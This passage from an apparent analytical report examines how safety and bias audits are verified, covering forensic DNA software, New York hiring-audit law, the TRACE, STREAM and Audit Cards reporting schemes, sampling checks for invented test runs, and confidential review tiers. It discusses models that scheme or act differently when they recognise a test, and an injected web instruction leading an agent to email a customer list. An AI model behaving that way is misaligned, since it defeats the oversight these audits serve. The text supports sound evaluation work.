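The standard also requires laboratories to "consider" what happens when an analyst overestimates or underestimates the number of people whose DNA is in a sample. The analyst must enter this number, which strongly affects the result. A laboratory can satisfy the requirement by changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without counting how often a wrong number leads to a wrong answer. New York's analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the software's false negatives occurred in such cases. Palm Beach and Maryland measured sensitivity and specificity using the true number, which analysts don't know in real cases.

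The laboratories also had no pass mark. ASB 018 defines validation as showing that the software meets "predetermined specifications", but does not require laboratories to write any. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but had not stated in advance what it expected. One New York report described false results as "not unexpected" and said a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, although nobody had tested whether analysts could.

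ASB 018 does not ensure that the laboratory itself does the work. According to the opening memo of the Colorado report, the software's developer submitted the summary and data files.

There is a case for flexible wording because laboratories handle different samples. A rule that everyone must test five-person mixtures would waste the time of a laboratory that never analyses them, and a standard that ignores how people work may find few users. Jin and colleagues reply that a standard can let each laboratory set its own limit and choose its range of samples, as long as it requires the laboratory to state both. This would take little effort and would let an outsider check whether the laboratory had kept to them.

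An outsider can currently detect some of the weaknesses by reading the reports. They state no limit before the results, and they often describe the amounts of DNA in the samples as "varying" without giving a range. But few reports are available. STRmix's makers say 91 American laboratories use it, while the only public repository that Jin and colleagues knew of held five reports.

### New York City's hiring audits

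New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that give software a decisive role in hiring or promotion to commission an independent "bias audit" every year and publish a summary. The audit must report impact ratios for race and sex, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

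According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely leave it to the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They do not specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers owe to job applicants. These low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law can cover one company and not another that uses identical software, depending on how much weight each gives the software's score. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

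Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and outsiders know about it only because others had archived a copy.

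A larger study found weaknesses in the audits themselves. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the law allows when real records are too scarce. The researchers could not tell which kind of data the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data consisted of applic
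scores generated by a random-number function in Python.

If all the scores come from the same random range, about half of each group will score above the overall median, and every impact ratio will be close to 1 whatever the real software does. An auditor can fill in the whole table without running the tool, and the only sign of this is a note about the source of the data, if the report includes one. This is the closest match to Developer B in the New York evidence.

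Real records were often incomplete too, with race or sex missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results in audits that disclosed the number of applicants affected. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. On the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants in race and sex, 28% could. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when this information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

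In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was unfavourable (below 0.8). This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in *Null Compliance*, because an audit contains many ratios and the later study covered more audits.

Readers also can't tell from the word "audit" who did the testing. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) states openly that the auditor gives an opinion on the company's assertions about its bias testing, while the company is responsible for making sure that the testing meets the criteria. But a job applicant who sees only the words "independent bias audit" might assume that the auditor had run the software. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* shows how auditors can be stricter than the law by turning its demands into criteria to check and adding sections on governance and risk assessment to the required calculation.

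Even visible flaws don't hurt a company if nobody looks for them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, told the city council that it took an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints. The New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department.

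DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. The department has since become more aggressive generally, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some audits examine a company's management and are not meant to measure what its software does. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors normally read the company's documents first, then interview staff and check a sample of records. They return for regular checks while the certificate is valid, usually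 for three years.

The certificate attests that the company has a working system of this kind, in which someone is responsible for AI risks and the company assesses those risks and the possible effects on people, then follows up on the problems it finds. This is useful to know because a company without such procedures may test one model carefully and forget to test the next.

One control in the standard's annex covers testing. It calls for the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria. The certifier can check that this procedure exists and that staff followed it. But the standard lets the organisation set its own criteria, and prescribes no tasks for a language model, no maximum rate of scheming and no replay in deployment-like contexts.

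Developer B might therefore qualify. Its procedure could say that two employees will review the training records before each release, and the certifier would find a record that they had spent an afternoon doing so. A strict certifier might object that reading documents is a poor way to validate a model, but the standard would not require B to match A's testing. The certificate would be genuine, with none of the misconduct alleged against Delve, a start-up that sells help with SOC 2 security reports. B would mislead readers only if it presented the certificate as evidence of how the model behaves. Readers can check such a claim against the certificate, which names an organisation and the activities it covers and gives no test scores.

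### The case for narrow claims

Defenders of restricted claims can reply that a narrow claim, even a poorly supported one, misleads people less than a broad one. A hospital choosing a model is better off reading that it "schemed in 5% of test runs, and we do not know the rate in ordinary use" than that it "rarely schemes". Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that misleading safety claims affect regulators' approvals, purchasing decisions and public trust. They also designed TRACE to be useful to auditors with limited access, who can narrow a claim to fit the evidence they have. If critics treated every restriction as a trick, developers might go back to vague reassurance.

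This is a good defence of Developer A, which would otherwise have had to exaggerate or stay silent about its results. It is much weaker for B, because a broader claim was not B's only alternative. B could have written that it had not run the model, which would have been more informative, though less flattering. The defence fails altogether for a developer that rewords a claim after a bad result, because readers then get a harmless statement about what the model can do instead of learning that it breached its limit.

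The defence also assumes that readers won't mistake a narrow claim for a broad one, but in New York they often did. The law called for a few ratios by race and sex, yet Gerchick and colleagues quote the press as saying that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor announced that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features. NYCLU, a civil liberties group, notes that the audits do not check whether the tools work as advertised, such as whether a video interview can measure "grit". Clearer restrictions might have helped, since none of the reports collected for *Null Compliance* explained enough for a job applicant to act on.

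A narrow claim can mislead even when it rests on real data and sound arithmetic. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a gap that was not statistically significant. An audit of only those totals, which is what the study understands New York's law to require, would have cleared the system. When the researchers followed candidates through the whole process, they found five disparities. The ratio between the sexes in shortlisting was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, both below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. The agency could truthfully have reported "no significant gender gap in overall hiring", but to avoid misleading readers it would also have had to say that nobody had checked which jobs the women were shortlisted for.

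## What a report must record so that outsiders can check the testing

Developer B could have told its readers that it never ran the model, but nothing obliged it to. Vishwarupe and colleagues try to create that obligation by listing items that every TRACE report must contain. B would have to leave most of the entries blank, which readers could see, or invent them. Invented entries would be lies, unlike B's original sentence, and outsiders could try to disprove them.

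### What each item in a TRACE report exposes

The claim specification states the claim in measurable terms, which exposes wording too vague to have been tested. B's employees searched some files for mentions of hidden actions, so they never had to decide whether a model that leaves a mistake out of its summary is hiding it. Anyone who scores several hundred runs has to decide that. But B could write a scoring rule without running any tests, and a developer that did run tests could write its specification afterwards and set the limit just above the results.

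The auditor documents what surrounds each task, in both test and deployment-like contexts, and where feasible matches every test task with a deployment-like one. Outsiders can then see when a report discusses ordinary use but nobody built an imitation of it. They still can't tell whether a developer who wrote convincing customer requests ever sent them to the model.

B relied partly on results for an earlier model. The entry for model version and settings would reveal this, because it includes the exact version, the date of access, the settings that control randomness, and the query budget (how many calls to the model the auditor could make). If B falsely entered the new model's name, it would have to keep the other details consistent with that claim. For example, if each run takes about 40 calls, 400 runs need about 16,000, so a stated budget of 5,000 would show that B could not have done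 all the runs on the new model.

Sample sizes and confidence intervals show when a conclusion rests on only a few runs, and they can help expose invented results. A rate of 5% cannot come from 30 runs, because one case in 30 is 3.3% and two are 6.7%. With 200 independent runs, a 5% rate has a 95% interval of roughly ±3 percentage points. An interval of ±0.5 points would take about 7,300 runs. These checks need only a calculator, but they won't catch someone who makes the invented numbers consistent.

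Replay coverage, the share of an evaluation that was replayed, shows readers when nothing was replayed. But a developer that replayed 20% of its evaluation can report that figure truthfully and still mislead readers by choosing the part where it expected the model to behave well. The percentage is therefore of little use unless the report also explains how the sample was chosen.

Cue-ablation results show whether anyone tried removing a test's artificial features before the report dismissed them. A developer can still game this item without lying by removing only trivial features, such as line spacing, and reporting that ED held steady. Readers can check for this by comparing the features the developer removed with the ones that gave the test away in the blind sorting exercise.

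The list of excluded cases matters most when a developer has done real testing and dislikes the result. Suppose a model schemes in 20 of 200 runs and the developer discards 15 of the 20 as software faults. The rate falls from 10% to 2.7% (5 of 185). The list would show that all 15 supposed faults occurred in runs where the model schemed. If the developer also deleted those runs from the list, only an independent count of the runs it started would reveal that some were missing.

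The last item, the original claim beside the restricted one, lets readers see whether the developer weakened the claim. This comparison won't reveal weak wording that the developer chose from the start.

TRACE reports do not have to include a transcript or score for each run, so someone who never ran the model could fabricate the whole report.

### How STREAM and Audit Cards compare

Two earlier proposals address some of the same questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For most criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum level and a full point for meeting a stricter one. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. Drawing on 25 papers and interviews with 10 experts,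 they chose six subjects for a report to cover: who did the evaluation, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what safeguards protected their integrity, and who reviewed the work. They say evaluators should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

| TRACE item | Nearest match in STREAM | Nearest match in Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|
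| Claim specification | The capability and threat in question, and which scores would indicate danger or rule it out | The scope and goal of the evaluation, and how to interpret its scores |
| Both sets of contexts | Prompts, tools and software for the test, but no deployment-like version | Assumptions about how the test relates to real-world outcomes |
| Model version and settings | The version tested, how it differs from the released one, active safeguards, and settings | Whether the evaluation covers the model or a wider system, and what changes would make the result obsolete |
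| Sample sizes and intervals | Numbers of questions and runs, with intervals | Left to specialist guidance on each type of test |
| Replay coverage | No replay, but an explanation of how evaluators chose any subset of questions | No replay, but a statement of whether anyone will repeat the evaluation |
| Cue-ablation results | Results under different safeguards or tools, or a statement that nobody tried this | No specific item |
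| Excluded cases | Questions the model refused and ambiguous questions that evaluators dropped | Limits in the sampling of data |
| Original and restricted claims | Conclusions, the evidence for them, and what would have overturned them | Limits on what the auditors can claim |

Neither proposal requires a replay, so a report could satisfy both and leave D, the rate in deployment-like contexts, unknown. Each also supplies something that TRACE lacks. To address developers that write their specification after seeing the results, STREAM gives full credit only if a report says whether the developer registered its interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside party. If a government institute received the limit in December, it can contradict a developer that quietly raised it in January. STREAM also covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release,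 which may explain a thin report better than its statistics do.

Audit Cards answers Goodman and Trehu's question about who conducts the audit. A report should disclose how the company chose the auditors, who paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed their methods. TRACE's minimum items include none of this, so a company's own staff and an outside laboratory could submit identical TRACE reports.

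Both proposals give credit for the admission that B avoided. Under STREAM, a report earns half a point for stating that nobody tested alternative conditions and the other half for explaining why. Staufer and colleagues give full marks on review process to a report that openly says it had none and justifies this.

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues also tried to prevent the kind of minimal compliance that the forensic standard ASB 018 allows. They replaced vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how developers made the test, with specific ones, such as whether it gives the question-writers' experience. But STREAM grades only the reporting. A report can comply fully even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. A company that advertised a high STREAM score as proof of safety would therefore be audit-washing.

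### Verdicts that must cite what the agent did

A stricter approach is to control what may count as evidence. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) presents a specification for evaluating AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a database. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which created and maintains the specification.

Suppose an evaluator plants an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page emails a customer list to a stranger. To conclude that the agent obeyed an untrusted instruction, the evaluator must cite both the planted text and something the agent did, such as its call to the email tool, a passage of its output or a change in the system. The planted text alone shows only that someone attempted an attack. A "sent" message from the email tool counts only alongside the agent's call to that tool. An AI judge's opinion never counts as evidence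 of an action, even if a panel of judges agrees. The specification combines 11 types of evidence with 10 sources, and only 14 of the 110 combinations can show what an agent did.

A verdict is PROVEN if code or an identified human reached it and it cites evidence of this kind. If a check observes only a narrower stand-in for the behaviour, the result must also recur in every retest. A proven failure leads to a BLOCK recommendation. A failure that only AI judges detected can lead at most to REVIEW, which means a human has to decide before release. Bousetouane accepts this limit even though some harms, such as an invented medical fact, may be detectable only by judging what the text means.

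The rules on missing evidence matter more for Developer B. An undecided check never counts as a pass, and the record must list each required test that did not happen and why. Readers need this list because the recommendation is PASS whenever nothing has triggered REVIEW or BLOCK. B's two employees might try to get around the rules by offering their own signatures, since a human sign-off is one of the types of evidence that can establish behaviour. The requirements for a particular behaviour can prevent this by making a record of an action mandatory, as they do for untrusted instructions.

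Software can rebuild the final record from the underlying files and compare the two. It uses digests, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. In one demonstration, the recommendation in a record was changed from BLOCK to PASS, and the software rejected the record on three grounds. This check detects tampering with a genuine record, but it cannot show that the underlying files came from a real run, as Bousetouane acknowledges. B could write a consistent set of fake tool calls and obtain a valid record.

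### Checking a report by re-performance

Finding invented runs requires a second party to repeat part of the work. The checker can pick some of the reported runs at random, ask for their full records, confirm that each run took place, and rescore it.

Let f be the share of reported runs that never took place. A run drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − f, so n independent draws are all genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one invented run, the checker needs this probability to be no more than 0.05:

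n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 10% of the runs are invented, the checker needs 29 random draws to have at least a 95% chance of drawing an invented one, since 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. As a rule of thumb, the checker needs about 3 / f draws, where f is the fraction of runs that are invented.

| Share of runs that never took place | Draws needed for a very long report | Draws needed for a report of 200 runs |
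|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 27 |
| 5% | 59 | 51 |
| 1% | 299 | 155 |

The last column is lower because the checker doesn't draw the same run twice, so each genuine run drawn from a list of 200 raises the share of invented runs among the rest.

If B invented every run, a single draw would expose it. Larger samples are needed to catch a developer that did most of its testing and made up the rest, perhaps because time ran out before release. Checking these samples still takes much less work than the original testing. A checker who draws 59 runs out of 5,000 has a 95% chance of catching a developer that made up one run in twenty.

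The calculation assumes that the developer fixed its records before the draw. Otherwise it could wait to hear which 29 runs the checker wanted and carry out only those. One solution is for the developer to publish a digest of every record with its report, before the checker picks any numbers. A record written or altered later would not match its digest. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the same technique to audit claims about models that developers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run. It publishes a digest for each source file it captured.

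The checker must also be able to recognise an invented run. If the checker spots only half of them, a 10% invention rate is as hard to detect as a 5% rate would otherwise be, and detecting it takes 59 draws instead of 29. Transcripts alone are weak evidence, since B could ask any language model to write a plausible account of a test going well. Records held by someone else are better evidence. For example, if B rents its computers, the cloud provider's logs should show activity at the stated times.

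A checker can also rerun the tasks to test the reported rate. A model's output varies, so a new run will rarely match the old transcript, and the checker has to compare rates instead. Suppose B invents a scheming rate of 5%, and the checker reruns 29 tasks and sees scheming in eight. If the true rate were 5% and the runs were independent, eight or more would occur about once in 15,000 attempts. The reported rate is then almost certainly wrong for the model as the checker ran it. The checker would learn much less from seeing no scheming, because that would happen 23% of the time at a true rate of 5% and nearly 5% of the time at a true rate of 10%. Reruns also can't show that the original runs took place, because B might have guessed the rate correctly.

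If all 29 runs in a sample are genuine, the checker can reject the idea that 10% or more of the reported runs were invented, at the usual 95% level, but a few might still be. Sampling the reported runs also can't reveal any that the developer left out. A developer could run 400 tests and report only the 200 with the best results, and every sampled run would still be genuine. To catch this, the checker has to compare the report with an outside count of the calls made to the model.

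Re-performance depends on records that companies rarely publish. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* found that none of the 16 eligible sources it examined had released outputs for each test question in a form that allowed a comparison on the same tasks. Its own per-question outputs are available in 88 files. Full publication may be unwise for dangerous subjects, and STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details if an independent body confirms that it has received them. Financial auditors have long been expected to keep similar records, from which another auditor can follow what they did.

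### How much current reports let readers check

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) tried to verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only about 13 of them (21%) were directly verifiable. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran it. A complete TRACE report would remove much of the first two, but the third requires the developer to give outsiders access to its files or its model.

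Safety claims may be less well supported than average. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from model documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and from reports by the benchmarking project HELM. Of all the claims, 38.1% had good support, compared with 26.3% of the safety claims. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Chaudhury's, because a claim can have good support in a document without giving outsiders enough detail to verify it.

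More detailed reviews suggest which records are missing. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed for spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 applicable criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have overturned the conclusion. B would find the last of these the hardest to supply honestly, because no test result could have changed its conclusion.

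Reports met fewer criteria for individual evaluations than the combined total suggests. For any one evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's report fully or partly met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria. It did give confidence intervals for a virology test, which the other two reports did not, but it left out the human scores that they included. Companies could improve their reports considerably just by adopting one another's reporting practices.

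Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what they evaluated (1.25). They scored only 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the company chose and paid its evaluators. The high score for limitations calls for some caution, because many reports discussed them only in general terms, and B can write a general statement of limits without running any tests.

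Companies seem to have become less open since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may reflect changes in the assessment. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers revised the 100 indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The pattern within the scores is more informative than the drop. Companies tended to disclose the results of their evaluations but were weaker on methods, outside involvement and reproducibility.

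None of these figures shows how many companies skipped their tests. One developer could test for weeks and publish a single paragraph, while another could invent a thorough report and score well. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) addresses this by giving each document two ratings, one for how well it explains a claim and one for confidence in the evidence. A clear document that relies mainly on secret or unspecified evidence can rate high on explanation but only "low" on confidence. Two ratings are better than a single score because a reader deciding whether to trust a model needs the confidence rating more.

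### Why a repeatable test can measure the wrong thing

Suppose a checker confirms that all of Developer A's runs are genuine, repeats them and gets the same scores. The test is repeatable, but it may not be valid, meaning that its scores may not measure what the claim is about. For example, if A's scoring rule counts only false statements as hiding a mistake, a model that hides mistakes by leaving them out will score zero every time. More runs would make A more certain of that score but would not correct the flaw in the scoring rule.

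Something similar happened with the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, so it could no longer distinguish the two models. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but anyone who repeated OpenAI's test faithfully would still have missed the improvement.

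Faulty software can cause the same problem in an audit. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested whether superficial edits to benchmark questions, such as relabelling the answers, changed two models' scores. The software stored the edits in a field that its scoring code did not read. A check of another part of the software, which did read that field, suggested that only 0.2% of the edits had failed on one benchmark and 1.8% on the other. On both benchmarks, none of the relabelling had reached the questions that were scored. It therefore could not have affected the scores, and rerunning the same software would again have made the models appear unaffected by it.

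Li and colleagues also found that one of their programs could read only 44% of a model's answers on a benchmark and marked the rest wrong. They introduced another fault while repairing an earlier one. Their study shows that careful people can make several such mistakes in a single project without any of them being visible in the final numbers. It covers only two models and five benchmarks, so it cannot show how common these mistakes are.

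Cue ablation is vulnerable to this fault. An auditor might try to remove the benchmark-style formatting, see no change in ED, and conclude that the formatting did not matter, when the model had received the formatted version each time. The TRACE report would be complete and honest, and re-performing the audit with the same software would give the same result. The auditor can guard against this by saving the exact text that reached the model in every run and comparing the versions. The auditor can also try the whole procedure on a model with a known difference between test and deployment, such as the one that researchers trained to add type hints only in tests. An ED of zero for that model would mean that the audit is faulty.

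Choosing the right thing to measure takes judgement that no saved record can replace. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces the problem to what someone claims, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. Developer A's claim is about hidden actions, but its test counted false statements. An outsider could spot the mismatch by reading the scoring rule alongside a few transcripts in which the model made a mistake and never mentioned it. This is a good reason for developers to publish sample transcripts even when the numbers are sound, and for checkers to read some of the runs they draw instead of only confirming that the runs exist.

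## Checking claims whose evidence is confidential

Developers can't publish every transcript. If a model correctly explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the transcript is the best evidence of what the model can do, but anyone who reads it also gets the explanation. The test questions can also be hazardous, since a good set of them reveals which steps attackers find hardest. Real conversations like the ones Anthropic compared with its tests contain customers' private business, and details of how a company trains its models would help its competitors. Published questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they were trained on the answers.

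These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Instructions for making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades, while a training method loses its commercial value once rivals work it out. Outsiders who can't see the material can't easily tell which reason applies, or whether the material exists. Developer B could truthfully write that its "evaluation materials are confidential", because the files its two employees read are confidential.

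A developer with evidence too sensitive to release can publish a harmless substitute, such as the model's results on similar questions about safe chemicals. It can also show the original evidence to outsiders who agree to keep it secret. Or it can keep the evidence to itself and make a weaker claim.

### Three tiers of disclosure

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues turned these options into a proposed rule for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They complain of an "evidential inversion", in which the claims that matter most are the hardest to check. Safety claims seldom come with the code and fixed test set that usually accompany a paper on image recognition.

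Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in their paper and assign each one to a tier.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute for it, the model version, and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
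| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but experts can review the material in confidence | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why the other tiers are impossible | Background only |

A claim that is restricted in this narrower sense can stay in the paper, but it can't be used to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards, or is fit for release. The rule would stop Developer B from using a claim to justify releasing the model if B won't show anyone the evidence.

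The rule is hard on some honest developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a live system for measuring help with weapons as an example of material that might be too dangerous even for confidential review. A developer that had used such a system carefully would get no more credit than one that had made up its results. This seems right for readers, who can't tell the two apart, and it also gives developers a reason to design tests that outsiders can inspect.

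### An invented submission

Vishwarupe and colleagues show how the tiers would work using an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The model's developers have trained it on a written set of principles (a constitution) to refuse dangerous requests. The invented paper makes three claims, labelled C1 to C3.

C2 is in the public tier and concerns the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses on a public benchmark. The text says that training "reduces" this share from 71% to 94%. Training was meant to increase it, so "reduces" is presumably a slip for "raises", which any reader can spot because both figures are given. A reader can also use the 95% interval for the rise of 23 percentage points, 19.4 to 26.7, to work out that roughly 750 responses were scored before training and 750 after, if the responses were independent. The entry for C2 doesn't give this number, but a reader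 who downloaded the prompts could check whether it was plausible.

C1 is in the controlled tier and matters more. It states that the model stays below the developer's threshold for giving medium-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, based on 2,400 secret prompts. A confidential panel receives the prompts, the instructions for the AI judges, the score for each prompt, the reasons for the threshold and access to the exact model version. The public gets a summary and the panel's statement, which finds C1 "adequately supported within the stated scope" but lists three caveats:

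- The AI judge disagreed with most of the human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors did not allow for this when comparing the result with the threshold.
- The authors tested the model without the extra software that would let it work as an agent.
- Nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

The imaginary public summary understates these gaps by calling them minor. Eight percent of 2,400 prompts is 192 answers, and with a sample of only 200, the true figure could be anywhere from about 100 to 280. If the model came close to the threshold, that many errors could conceal a breach. The last caveat could be worse, because a model that recognised the test might have withheld knowledge that it would give an attacker. In TRACE's terms, C1 is ED-undetermined as a claim about use.

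The invented paper's title goes further, claiming that refusal training "reduces" the model's help to below the threshold. C1 includes no comparison with a model that lacked the training, and its test used a version with relaxed refusals. C2 does compare the model before and after training, but it counts refusals and does not measure how much an attacker would learn. Each claim could pass its review while the title remained unsupported. Reviewers of a real paper would need to check the title against the list of claims, because the title is what most people will repeat.

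Claim C3 is in the restricted tier. The developer reports that it monitored the deployed model for 90 days and saw no sign that incidents were escalating. This may be true and even reassuring, but outsiders can't judge how closely the developer monitored the model, so the claim may be used only as context.

### Objections to a confidential panel

Few people are qualified to judge such tests, and some of those people have ties to the companies that run the tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues would draw the panel mainly from academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, who would serve fixed three-year terms. The proposal's main text allows only these two groups, but an appendix also allows people from evaluation groups such as METR, provided that no single developer supplies most of the group's funding. Members would have to withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with the submitting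 authors in the past five years or taken the organisation's money in the past two. Sensitive files would stay on the secure systems of a host institution, which would log everyone who opened them. The conference's senior organisers would choose the host, so that authors could not choose a lenient one.

These rules reduce the risk of capture but shrink an already small pool, which makes the capacity problem worse. The proposal therefore starts without a panel. In the first year, NeurIPS would only add five questions to the checklist that authors already complete. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers, spending 40 to 60 hours on each. Each member would have about six to twelve hours per paper, enough to read the records closely and rescore some answers but probably not to repeat a large evaluation. If demand grew, the organisers could give simpler cases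 to a single reviewer.

Companies might also avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review, and that a claim that cannot survive even confidential scrutiny is doubtful. This reply works for research papers but is much less convincing for system cards and risk reports, because no conference has to accept those documents before customers read them. Companies put most of the claims they use to justify a release in these documents. A company could send NeurIPS its best-documented research and publish its weaker safety claims on its own website.

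The proposal is a position paper and doesn't bind anyone, including NeurIPS. But its idea of matching the strength of a claim to the access outsiders had is useful beyond conferences. A regulator or a large customer could apply it to a system card, for example.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

The NeurIPS proposal would label controlled papers "Confidentially Reviewed", but readers can't tell from such a label how thorough the review was. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to supply this information.

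At AAL-1, the auditor mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system. It relies heavily on information from the company, so it largely has to trust that the company's records are genuine and that the company has not left out unfavorable ones. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, depends less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company, which can include risks from models that only its staff use.

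AAL-3 leaves even less to trust, but Brundage and colleagues say that only AAL-4 can rule out deception serious enough to matter, so a company determined to mislead its auditor might succeed at any lower level. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

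Suppose Developer B fabricated 200 runs and hired an auditor. An auditor at AAL-1 who accepted B's files as genuine could check the arithmetic and approve the report. At AAL-2, the auditor might ask for records of computing use and interview the staff who supposedly did the work, and B's two employees would struggle to give consistent accounts. A reader can therefore learn from the level which kinds of dishonesty the audit could have caught, but not whether the auditor chose a sensible test.

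Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. The company could correct factual mistakes in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. Its board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. In practice, what counts as a factual correction depends on the terms the auditor negotiates.

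### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR in 2026, over a safety claim about the company's own research, show how the terms of such checks can vary. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The worry is that models could help build their successors faster than anyone can make those successors safe. The evidence comes from trends in test scores, staff surveys and interviews, so an outsider can't settle the matter by running a released model.

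METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence once, in a May review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also wrote a second, milder version of its review in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, but advised readers to use the original. Readers who saw only the corrected report and the milder review might have thought the evidence had been adequate all along.

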